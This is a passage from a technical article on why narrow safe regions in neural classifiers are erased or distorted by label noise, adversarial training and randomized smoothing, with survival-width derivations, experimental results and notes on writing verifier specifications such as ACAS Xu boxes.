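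The theorem can't be improved much without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal give an example on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, with $1.01^d$ random training points. When $d$ is large, these points are so far apart that a classifier can give the wrong answer at the mislabelled points alone, and almost no other input is within reach of a mislabelled point. The example holds at any noise rate below 100%.

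Real networks do much worse than this ideal classifier. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image of a "0" and one of a "1". They flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted them all. With strong pixel noise, a range of flip rates sharply raised the adversarial error while leaving the test error close to zero. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. The network had learned the correct labels by step 20. By step 160 it had also fitted the wrong labels, and it had far more adversarial examples. Stopping early therefore helps, and adversarial training also leaves some wrong labels unfitted.

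The same pattern appeared on the full MNIST data and on CIFAR-10. Paleka and Sanyal use the CIFAR-10 results to check whether their theorem could explain it. A network reached 80% adversarial error at a change of 0.001 with 70% label noise, and at a change of 0.004 with 10% noise. A fourfold larger change thus made up for a sevenfold drop in noise. For coverage by balls to explain this, the images would need fewer than two effective dimensions, which is not plausible.

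Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks misclassify a wider region around a mislabelled point than they need to, especially away from the data. To test this, they placed 50 points almost exactly in a plane in three-dimensional space, flipped 10% of the labels and trained networks that fitted all of them. Within the plane, only small areas lay within 0.04 of a wrong label. But 0.04 above the plane almost everything belonged to one class, and 0.04 below it almost everything belonged to the other, so a small step off the plane could change the class of nearly any point. A conflicting label in a narrow region could likewise affect far more of the region than its immediate surroundings. The experiment was very small, though, and they leave the general claim about neural networks as a conjecture.

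### Random errors and human errors

The theorem assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal find that this random noise is nearly as harmful as an attacker who chooses where to place the wrong labels. With twice the radius and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, random noise produces at least half of the attacker's adversarial risk.

Human labelling errors reduce robustness less than random ones do. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people labelled each image by majority vote. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, as were about 40% of those in CIFAR-100, which has many more classes. Networks that fitted the human labels were more robust than networks that fitted the same proportion of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the networks that fitted human labels were almost as robust as networks trained on the correct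 labels.

The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. Paleka and Sanyal support this with a score for how much a network's performance on an image depends on having that image in its training set. Mislabelled images had higher scores than average. This is less reassuring for a narrow safe region, which may consist of unusual inputs. Human errors would then be concentrated where the target behaviour has to hold, and a robustness figure averaged over all inputs would barely reflect them.

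### A rule or an isolated exception

A narrow safe region is an exception to the behaviour around it, and a conflicting label is an exception within that region. A network could learn either exception as a rule based on some feature, or it could memorise individual cases and classify new inputs by their similarity to them. The difference matters most for nearby inputs that were not in the training set.

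Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) devised a test for this in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. One feature determines the correct class and a second is irrelevant. In the first condition, the irrelevant feature never appears in training. In the second, it appears with only one class. Learners in both conditions are then tested on inputs that combine the irrelevant feature with the other class. A learner that follows the simplest rule should do equally well in both conditions.

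In one test, networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". Before a network had seen this word, it classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. After training on added reviews in which the word appeared with only one of the two sentiments, its accuracy fell to 30.1%. The added reviews were all labelled correctly, and the rule that worked before would have fitted them too.

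Removing data could therefore help. Networks learned to recognise men in photographs of faces from a training set with no blond men, and were then tested on blond men. They were right 60% of the time when the training set included blond women and 75% when it didn't. Including some examples of the missing combination also brought accuracy close to that of the first condition, even when the features were just as strongly correlated overall. Correctly labelled contrary examples outside a narrow region can thus spoil the behaviour inside it if they share a conspicuous feature with its inputs. The obvious remedy is to add target examples with the same feature.

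Cheng and Lippl (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions*, studied how a network stores a single exception. The network learns an order from A down to G by training on neighbouring pairs, such as A above B and B above C. One more training pair breaks this order by putting E above C. The network then has to rank the items in pairs it has never seen.

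The fuller account is Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. It analyses a simplified network with fixed random features, in which only the last layer learns. For an unseen pair of items $j$ and $k$, the output is a difference between two learned ranks, $r_j - r_k$. For a training pair with label $y$, it is

$$m\,y + (1-m)(r_j - r_k), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 1/c}.$$

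In this formula, $m$ is the weight on the memorised answer, and $c$ is larger when the penalty on large weights is weaker. The number $\alpha$ describes how the network represents a pair. When $\alpha$ is 0, the network represents the two items separately, so it can rank them but can't store the exception. When $\alpha$ is 1, it represents each pair as a unit, so it can memorise anything but can't compare new pairs. A typical ReLU network with one hidden layer has an $\alpha$ of about 0.15.

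Between these extremes, the network memorises the exception for that one pair, but the exception also distorts the ranks. Items above the exceptional stretch move down and items below it move up. If the shift is large enough, the network puts B below F, although neither was part of the exception. In the seven-item example, it avoids such mistakes only if $\alpha$ is below 0.3. With a stronger weight penalty, the network also starts to get the training pairs C against D and D against E wrong, even though it still gets the exception right.

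Cheng and Lippl found the same errors in Llama and Qwen language models that they had fine-tuned on the results of matches between invented sports teams. Accuracy was mostly better than chance for comparisons on one side of the exception. It varied widely for comparisons across the exception, and some models got these wrong more often than right. The parallel is loose because ordered lists differ from regions in a continuous space. But the results suggest that correct answers on an exception's training examples are weak evidence of how a model will handle inputs between those examples or just outside the exception.

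### When a finer description of the input helps

Some training examples conflict because the input lacks information that determines the correct label. For example, suppose a robot must stop when its operator makes a stop gesture, but 40% of the examples with that gesture are labelled "go" because a bystander made it. If the camera image is cropped to the hand, the two cases look the same. Adding the person's identity to the input separates them, so each input has a single correct label. The specification must also change to require a stop only when the operator makes the gesture.

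Adding a feature that only partly separates the cases can make the model's behaviour worse. In the same example, suppose the added feature is whether the gesture took place outdoors, as half of them did. Contrary labels might make up 70% of the outdoor examples and 10% of the indoor ones, which still averages 40%. An averaging model without the feature would stop every time, since 60% of the labels are "stop". Adding the feature makes it keep going outdoors, even when the operator gives the signal.

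Extra detail unrelated to the conflict can also do harm. In the experiment with two digit images, Sanyal and colleagues also tried very weak pixel noise. The copies of each image were then so similar that the network couldn't fit the flipped labels. It learned each image's majority label instead, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. Stronger noise contained no information about why a label was wrong, but it made the copies different enough for the network to memorise the errors.

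Krestnikov found a related effect when a visible digit in a maths problem determined which wrong answer appeared but did not predict whether the answer would be wrong. The correct answer's share of the probability still fell from 55% to 43% in a model with 474 million parameters. This may reflect lower confidence in general, since the correct answer remained more probable than the specific wrong answer tied to the digit.

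A finer description therefore resolves a conflict only if it captures the real reason for the contrary labels, the system can observe that reason when it has to act, and the specification allows the contrary behaviour in those cases. Random annotator errors fail the first condition, and the remedy is to correct or remove the labels. The ACAS Xu conflict over property 7 fails the third, because two of the lookup tables recommend strong turns that the property forbids regardless of the other inputs. An additional sensor could not reconcile the tables with the property, so the developers would have to change one or the other.

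## Why robustness methods can erase a narrow region

Robustness methods can erase a narrow region from a classifier even when every training label in the region is correct. If the robustness radius is too large for the region's width, the classifier that does best on the robust objective has no such region.

### Adversarial training and the length of the boundary

*Adversarial training* fits a model to the worst input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each training example, where $\varepsilon$ is the robustness radius. For a neural network, each training step first searches near an example for an input with a high loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, analyse an idealised version in which the classifier can be any set $A$ of inputs that get the answer "stop". The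 aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\|\tilde x-x\|<\varepsilon}\big|1_A(\tilde x)-y\big|\Big],$$

where $1_A$ is 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside it, and the label $y$ is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "go". An example counts as an error if any input within $\varepsilon$ of it gets the wrong answer.

Every misclassified example is therefore an error, and so is every correctly classified example less than $\varepsilon$ from the edge of $A$. Bungert and colleagues use this to rewrite the objective exactly as

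$$\Pr[\text{misclassified}] + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A).$$

The second term is the share of examples that are correct but too close to the boundary. They lie in two strips, with "stop" examples just inside the boundary and "go" examples just outside. For small $\varepsilon$, the area of each strip is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, so $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ behaves like a length. This length is weighted by the number of examples nearby, so a stretch of boundary with no examples within $\varepsilon$ adds nothing to the term.

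A thin band has a lot of boundary for its area. In the square from the first section, a band of width 0.02 has an area of 0.04, and its two edges have a total length of 4. A square patch with the same area has a perimeter of 0.8. If examples are spread evenly, the band contains as many "stop" examples as the patch but incurs about five times the penalty when $\varepsilon$ is small.

The penalty also changes the shape of regions that survive. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, followed the best boundary as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero. Each piece of the boundary moves at a speed that depends on its curvature and on how the density of examples changes nearby. The curvature part is the same as in mean curvature flow, which shortens and smooths surfaces. The edges of a straight band have no curvature, so curvature does not gradually close the band. The band disappears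 when removing it gives a lower total loss than keeping both edges.

### The survival width

The width at which this happens is easy to calculate for a long straight band. Let $\rho_1$ be the density of "stop" examples inside the band and $\rho_0$ the density of "go" examples on either side. We assume that both densities are constant, all labels are correct, and the "go" areas are wide compared with $\varepsilon$. All losses below are per unit length of the band.

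Abandoning the band makes every "stop" example an error, at a cost of $\rho_1 w$.

Keeping it means paying for two edges, which don't have to be in their true positions. Suppose the classifier moves an edge outwards by $s$, where $s$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and a negative value means inwards. The errors are then the "stop" examples within $\varepsilon - s$ of the true edge and the "go" examples within $\varepsilon + s$ of it. The edge costs

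$$(\varepsilon - s)\,\rho_1 + (\varepsilon + s)\,\rho_0.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the minimum is at one end of the range. If "go" examples are denser, the best choice is to move the edge inwards by $\varepsilon$, which costs $2\varepsilon\rho_1$. If "stop" examples are denser, the best choice is to move it outwards by $\varepsilon$, which costs $2\varepsilon\rho_0$. Two edges cost $4\varepsilon\min(\rho_0,\rho_1)$, and the band survives only if this is less than $\rho_1 w$:

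$$w > 4\varepsilon\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\rho_0}{\rho_1}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and equal densities, the band must be wider than 0.4. If $\rho_0$ is a quarter of $\rho_1$, it only has to be wider than 0.1. A band of width 0.3 is lost in the first case and kept in the second. The 0.02 band in the square, with equal densities, is lost once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.005, even though its centre line is 0.01 from either edge. At $\varepsilon = 0.006$, a classifier with both edges in the right place still gives robustly correct answers for "stop" examples on a central strip 0.008 wide, but it gives up "go" examples over a total width of 0.012.

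A classifier can keep the "stop" band and still fail the specification. Suppose "go" examples are twice as dense as "stop" examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the band is 0.5 wide. Both edges move inwards by 0.1, so the classifier outputs "go" on 40% of the region that needs "stop". If "go" examples are instead a quarter as dense as "stop" examples, the band widens. A band 0.3 wide becomes 0.5 wide, and the classifier outputs "stop" on every input that needs it and on some that don't. A robot that stops slightly too readily may be acceptable, but only if the specification does not require "go" right up to the edge.

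Only the ratio of the densities matters, so a developer can change the outcome by giving "stop" examples more weight in the objective. With equal densities and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a weight of 1.4 is enough to keep the band of width 0.3. The band of width 0.02 needs a weight of more than 20. It then spreads by 0.1 on each side, which makes it 11 times its correct width.

Pairing examples shows that no other choice of $A$ would do better. If a "stop" and a "go" example are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of both, and any classifier gets at least one of the two wrong there. The number of such pairs with no examples in common is therefore a lower limit on the number of errors. García Trillos and Murray prove that the best classifier reaches this limit, even when the classes differ in size. For the band, the largest set of pairs has total mass equal to the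 smaller of $4\varepsilon\min(\rho_0,\rho_1)$ and $\rho_1 w$, which matches the error totals above.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example of why the smaller density counts. With one class on each side of zero, both with density 1, an edge at zero has a boundary penalty of 2. Moving the edge slightly into either class reduces the penalty to 1, because the examples on both sides of the edge then have the same label, and those on the wrong side already count as errors and add nothing to the penalty. In the band calculation, this reduced penalty accounts for half of the $2\varepsilon\min(\rho_0,\rho_1)$ per edge, and the ordinary error from moving the edge by $\varepsilon$ accounts for the other half.

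Real densities rarely jump at an edge. When they vary smoothly, García Trillos and Murray show that the right-hand edge $b$ of an interval has to satisfy

$$\rho_1(b-\varepsilon) = \rho_0(b+\varepsilon),$$

with a mirror-image condition on the left. From its position at $\varepsilon = 0$, the edge first moves towards the side where examples of both classes together are sparser. In their example, the "stop" class follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the equally common "go" class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best ordinary classifier outputs "stop" from about −2.57 to 1.24. Solving the conditions at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ widens the interval to about −2.83 to 1.31. The equations follow each edge separately and do not detect when an interval should vanish, so a solution that looks reasonable for a thin interval may no longer be the best classifier.

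### Why small radii do little damage

A theorem in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) seems to conflict with all this. Treating each classifier as a set of points, they measure the greatest distance from any point of the best robust classifier $A_\varepsilon$ or the best ordinary classifier $A_0$ to the other set, within a fixed bounded area. This distance is at most $C\varepsilon$ when the boundary of $A_0$ is smooth and at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when it has corners. Earlier researchers had found that robustness and accuracy conflict for linear classifiers, but Morris and colleagues conclude that sufficiently flexible classifiers can have both.

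The two results agree because the theorem fixes the data distribution and then lets $\varepsilon$ shrink. A band of fixed width $w$ with equal densities survives once $\varepsilon$ is below $w/4$, and its edges are displaced by at most $\varepsilon$, as the theorem predicts. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed and the band gets thinner, it eventually vanishes. The constant $C$ obscures this difference because it depends on the densities, which change as the band gets thinner.

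The proof establishes the bound for $\varepsilon$ below some threshold $\varepsilon_0$, which also depends on the densities. For larger $\varepsilon$, it raises the constant $C$ until the bound is at least the width of the whole area of comparison, so the bound can hold even when a region is missing. The sharp-edged band does not meet the theorem's assumption that densities are continuous, but a band with slightly blurred edges can. If such a band is 0.02 wide and disappears at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and the area of comparison is 2 units across, $C$ has to be at least 400. For every $\varepsilon$ above 0.005, the theorem then allows an error of more than 2 units, over 100 times the width of the band.

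In a region that tapers to a point, cutting the corner back by a distance $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which reduces the penalty by an amount of order $\varepsilon r$. Misclassifying the examples in the corner adds an error of only about $r^3$, because the corner's area is of order $r^2$ and the two densities are nearly equal close to the edge. These amounts balance when $r$ is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a pointed tip can therefore recede by roughly 0.1, while a smooth edge moves by about 0.01.

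With a finite training set, the theorem also requires enough examples to resolve the boundary. In the smooth case, the theorem of Morris and colleagues requires roughly $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples in $d$ dimensions. For $\varepsilon = 0.005$ in the plane, that is about 1.6 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. They suspect that far fewer would be enough and attribute the excess to their proof technique.

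### Excessive invariance in trained networks

Trained networks also become insensitive to changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes ordinary adversarial examples from *invariance adversarial examples*, in which a small change alters the correct answer but not the model's answer. A "stop" input just inside an erased band is an example if it lies close to a "go" input that the model classifies correctly.

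They tested this on MNIST images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then changed each pixel of the test image towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At the 0.4 limit, the algorithm succeeded on 37% of its images and the hand edits on 88%.

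One network had been proved to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, where "correctly" meant with the original label. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but the specification required the same answer across changes that turned one digit into another. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network kept the original label for 96% and agreed with the human labels on 63%.

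Ordinary adversarial training had the same effect. When changes of up to 0.3 led people to relabel an image, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from few images, since the algorithm succeeded on only 21% at that limit. But agreement with people also fell as the training radius increased, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

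Tramèr and colleagues explain that ordinary tests miss the problem because MNIST contains almost no images that lie between two digits in this way. A network can therefore ignore large changes and still fit both the training and test sets. Here $\rho_1$ is close to zero, so abandoning the band adds almost no error. They improved agreement with people by adding small rotations and shifts during training, which made it harder for a network to rely on features that only happen to be robust. Even so, networks trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

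A distance measure would solve the problem in principle if it always put inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, studied a task whose correct answers are always known. A network predicts which edges of a weighted graph belong to its minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Attaching a second graph through a single new edge creates no new loop through the original edges, so their correct answers stay the same. But attaching it through two edges can create such a loop and remove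 one original edge from the tree.

Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer to ignore attachments through one edge. On graphs with 16 points, such attachments wrongly changed the prediction in 2.91% of cases before this training and in 0.52% to 2.02% after it, depending on the training method. Accuracy barely changed. But the model also responded less often to two-edge attachments that did change the correct answer, with the rate falling from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. It still responded about 99.5% of the time when the researchers changed the correct answer by lowering a weight inside the original graph, so a test with only that kind of change would have shown no harm.

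Tests of a narrow region should therefore enter it through the same kind of change that the model was trained to ignore. The trade-off was also avoidable here. Dong and Qin ran the conventionally trained model separately on each block of the graph (a piece that stays connected if any one point is removed). All observed violations disappeared, and both responses stayed at their earlier levels. This solution depends on knowing in advance which parts of the input can affect each answer.

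### Changing the radius from one example to another

A single radius for a whole data set cannot exceed half the distance between the closest examples with different labels, even for examples far from any boundary. The usable radius may be smaller. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, measured how far each training image is from the nearest blend of its closest neighbours in another class. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 1.375, but the smallest distance from an image to such a blend is 0.578. Most of the blends closer than 1.375 were blurs with no recognisable object. Training at a radius of 0.578 or more can therefore attach an image's label to an input that no longer shows the object, which amounts to adding label noise. Networks trained beyond this limit were less robust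 and generalised less well.

Researchers disagree about whether to use a smaller radius near the boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, list three earlier methods that reduce the radius or weight of examples near the boundary and two that increase their weight or emphasis. To compare the effects, they adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 per pixel. They defined *boundary samples* as correctly classified images that an attack could still cause the network to misclassify with a tenth of that radius.

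Reducing the radius for boundary samples to a tenth, or to zero, made almost no difference to the network's overall robustness, and an appropriate small radius improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing the radius for the other images greatly weakened robustness. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a reduced, fixed radius for boundary samples. This suggests that developers can stop demanding robustness close to a boundary with little loss of average robustness.

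The band calculation shows how much this would help. If "stop" examples have radius $\varepsilon_1$ and "go" examples have radius $\varepsilon_0$, two examples with different labels conflict when they are less than $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$ apart. The survival condition becomes

$$w > 2(\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\rho_0}{\rho_1}\right).$$

With equal densities and both radii at 0.1, the threshold is 0.4. Setting the radius of the "stop" examples to zero only halves it to 0.2, because the radius of the "go" examples on either side still extends into the band. That radius has to be small as well.

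A rule based on the model's current boundary may fail to do this. Once the band is gone, the model has no boundary near it, so the surrounding "go" examples no longer count as boundary samples and get the full radius again. The "stop" examples don't count either, because they are misclassified. A rule based on distance to the specified region would avoid this problem. The CIFAR-10 results are also averages, so losing a thin region would barely change them.

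### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* makes an existing classifier robust by classifying many noisy copies of the input and returning the most common answer. Each copy has random Gaussian noise added, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The method's main attraction is its *certificate*, a distance within which the smoothed answer provably cannot change, which it can provide even for networks too large for most other proof methods.

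Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, state the certificate that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had derived in 2019. If the most common answer has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has probability at most $p_B$, the certified radius in straight-line distance is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big].$$

With only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The exact probabilities are unknown, so a program estimates them from samples and allows for a small chance of error. The formula holds because the Lipschitz constant of $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is at most $1/\sigma$, meaning it cannot change faster than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. If the original boundary is flat, the certified radius is the exact distance to it.

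For a band, the noise can leave on either side. From a point on the centre line, a noisy copy stays inside with probability

$$p = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. "Stop" wins only if $p$ is above one half, which requires $w$ to exceed about $1.35\sigma$. Below that width, the smoothed classifier outputs "go" everywhere, even if the original classifier was perfect. The table shows what happens at several widths.

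| Width of the band | Noisy copies that stay inside, from the centre | Width after smoothing | Certified radius at the centre | True distance to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2\sigma$ | 45% | none left | none | $0.6\sigma$ |
| $1.4\sigma$ | 52% | $0.55\sigma$ | $0.04\sigma$ | $0.7\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | 68% | $1.87\sigma$ | $0.48\sigma$ | $\sigma$ |
| $4\sigma$ | 95% | $4.00\sigma$ | $1.69\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ |

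At $w = 2\sigma$, the band has lost only 7% of its width, but the certificate at the centre covers less than half the distance to the edge. The formula uses only the probabilities, so the certificate must hold for the least favourable shape with those probabilities, which is a flat boundary much closer to the centre than the band's real edges. A slightly thinner band vanishes. The band of width 0.02 disappears once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.015, while Mohapatra and colleagues note that researchers have used values of $\sigma$ up to 1.0 on images.

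The number of input dimensions does not affect these figures, because only the noise across the band matters. A region that is small in every direction is much more vulnerable. For a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions with $c$ classes, Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the region vanishes whenever

$$\sigma > \frac{R\sqrt{c}}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The noise typically has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so in many dimensions most noisy copies leave the ball once $\sigma$ exceeds $R/\sqrt{d}$. In a two-class test with $R = 1$ and 50 dimensions, the ball disappeared at $\sigma = 0.141$, while the bound guarantees only that it disappears by $\sigma = 0.2$. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the two-class bound is about $0.026R$.

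Unbounded regions can also shrink. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a cone-shaped region retreats from its tip by a distance proportional to $\sigma$ but never vanishes. With two classes, this happens to every cone narrower than a half-space.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed large differences between classes in networks trained on images with the same amount of noise that the smoothing added. These figures are dated, since later systems that remove the noise before classifying are more accurate.

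| $\sigma$ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Mean certified radius, correct answers only | Mean certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

If a developer looked only at correctly classified images, more noise would seem to help throughout. When wrong answers count as a radius of zero, the average stops rising at about $\sigma = 0.5$, and by then accuracy on the worst class is below 43%. Cats were the worst class at both $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 1.00$. Shrinking regions probably explain part of the decline, but some of it may occur because noise can also hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

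Training on noisy images counteracts some of the shrinkage. For networks trained without noise, smoothing at $\sigma = 0.12$ reduced accuracy on the worst class to zero. Training on more noisy copies of each image did not reliably help. At $\sigma = 1.00$, accuracy on the worst class rose from 22% with one copy to 28% with 10, but fell to 3% with 50. Mohapatra and colleagues explain that noisy training enlarges compact classes, and at high noise levels some of these can expand into regions that belong to other classes.

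### Noise that varies with the input

Smoothing preserves a narrow region only if the noise is small, but more noise can give larger certified radii to inputs far from any boundary. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) illustrate this with a disc in the plane that belongs to one class except for a thin sector of a second class. With the same noise level everywhere, the smoothed classifier assigned part of the sector to the other class. It classified some of those points correctly when the noise was lower near the boundary, even though the average noise level was the same.

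The ordinary certificate assumes the same noise at an input and at every altered version of it. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that methods that break this assumption may not have sound guarantees. An attacker who alters the input would also alter the noise, so the original and the altered input would effectively go through two different smoothed classifiers.

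Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much the noise level can vary between images before certification becomes impossible. Suppose the most common answer has probability 0.999 on a CIFAR-10 image with noise level $\sigma_0$. No certificate of this kind can then cover an image with a noise level below $0.953\sigma_0$, however close the two images are. At a probability of 0.9, the limit is $0.973\sigma_0$ for CIFAR-10 and $0.997\sigma_0$ for the larger ImageNet images.

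The limit is so strict because random noise in high dimensions has a nearly constant length. With 3,072 dimensions and $\sigma = 0.5$, almost all noise has a length within about 1 of 27.7. At $\sigma = 0.45$, the typical length is 24.9. The two sets of noisy images barely overlap, so the classifier's answers on one set are almost no evidence about its answers on the other. The noise level therefore can't fall gradually from a high value to a low one over a short distance.

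*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the noise level between inputs without changing it gradually. It proves that the ordinary certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified area, whatever happens outside it. One model chooses a noise level from a fixed list, and the system then classifies the input with that level. The certified radius is the smaller of the distance over which the chosen noise level provably stays the same and the distance over which the class does. On CIFAR-10, this gave relative improvements in certified accuracy of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75 over earlier methods that vary the noise. It takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

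For a thin region, the system fails at the model that chooses the noise level. This model is itself a smoothed classifier, and Sun and colleagues give it at least as much noise as the highest level on the list so that it does not limit the final radius. The calculation for the band applies to this model too. If the highest level is 0.25, a strip of inputs assigned to a low level must be wider than about 0.34 to survive the smoothing, so a band of width 0.02 cannot have its own noise level.

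The low noise level would have to cover the band and about 0.16 on each side of it. The band could then survive if that level were below 0.015, but the "go" inputs in the wider strip would also have low noise and therefore small certified radii. The strip also has to be somewhat wider than the minimum so that the noise level stays certifiably constant around each input in the band. Someone has to know where the band is to set this up, because a model trained to choose noise levels from examples may have too few examples from the band to learn that the band needs a different level.

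## Ways to specify the region

A requirement on a narrow safe region has the general form

$$\text{for every } x \in D,\quad f(x) \in S,$$

where $f$ is the network, $D$ the set of covered inputs and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs.

$S$ is usually easy to write. For the robot in the first section, it contains only the answer "stop". $D$ is much harder, because it should contain every image in which the operator makes the stop gesture, and nobody knows how to turn that into conditions on pixel values. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers use machine learning because they can't define the class precisely, but they need such a definition to verify the trained network.

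A specification can also require a property to hold with some minimum probability rather than for every input. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a network's output is unsafe. For a thin region, that probability has to be conditional on the input lying in $D$, because a classifier that misses the region can still be right on almost all inputs.

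### Writing the requirement for a verifier

Verifiers search for counterexamples, so their input files describe a violation of the requirement. Most tools use the VNN-LIB language for these files. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that whoever writes the file has to negate the requirement by hand. For the band, the file should describe a point with $|x_1| \le 0.01$ where "go" scores at least as high as "stop".

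If the writer forgets to negate the property, the verifier searches for a point in the band where "stop" scores higher. When the network outputs "go" everywhere, even in the band, no such point exists, and the verifier wrongly reports the property as proved. Swapping the two limits on $x_1$ also produces a false success, because $D$ is then empty and every network passes.

To allow for rounding, organisers of the field's annual contest used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. A tolerance of 0.001 on each side would widen the 0.02 band by 10%. The correct answer in the added strips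 is "go", so even a perfect classifier would appear to fail. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the stated limits exactly. If its output meets them only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

### Boxes on named inputs

A box sets a minimum and maximum value for each input. This form suits control systems because their inputs are physical quantities. For ACAS Xu property 2, $D$ is the following box.

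| Input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 55,947.691 feet | 60,760 feet |
| Angle to the intruder | −3.141592 radians | 3.141592 radians |
| Intruder's heading | −3.141592 radians | 3.141592 radians |
| Own speed | 1,145 feet per second | 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 feet per second | 60 feet per second |

The property sets only the lower limits on distance and own speed and the upper limit on the intruder's speed. The other bounds are the ends of the input ranges. $S$ contains every output in which "clear of conflict" scores lower than at least one other advisory, so a counterexample is a point in the box where "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as all four others.

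An aviation expert can read this table and dispute any number in it, but errors are still possible, especially in a thin box. Property 5 requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and it restricts the intruder's heading to between −3.141592 and −3.136592 radians, a range of about 0.29 degrees. A heading of 3.1415 points in almost the same direction as −3.1415 but lies outside the box, because angles wrap around at ±π. Covering both sides requires a second box, and Property 6 allows two ranges in this way for the angle to the intruder.

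Boxes fit badly when a thin region runs diagonally. A band tilted by 45 degrees runs from one corner of the square to the opposite one, so the smallest box around it is the whole square. The largest square box that fits inside the band has sides of about 0.014. A chain of 141 of these, placed corner to corner, runs the length of the band but covers only half of its area. Such regions are likely in practice. For example, a rule might apply when two aircraft flying straight at each other are 20 to 21 seconds apart, so the limits on distance depend on the closing speed.

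A pair of linear inequalities describes the tilted band exactly:

$$-\frac{w}{\sqrt 2} \le x_1 + x_2 \le \frac{w}{\sqrt 2}.$$

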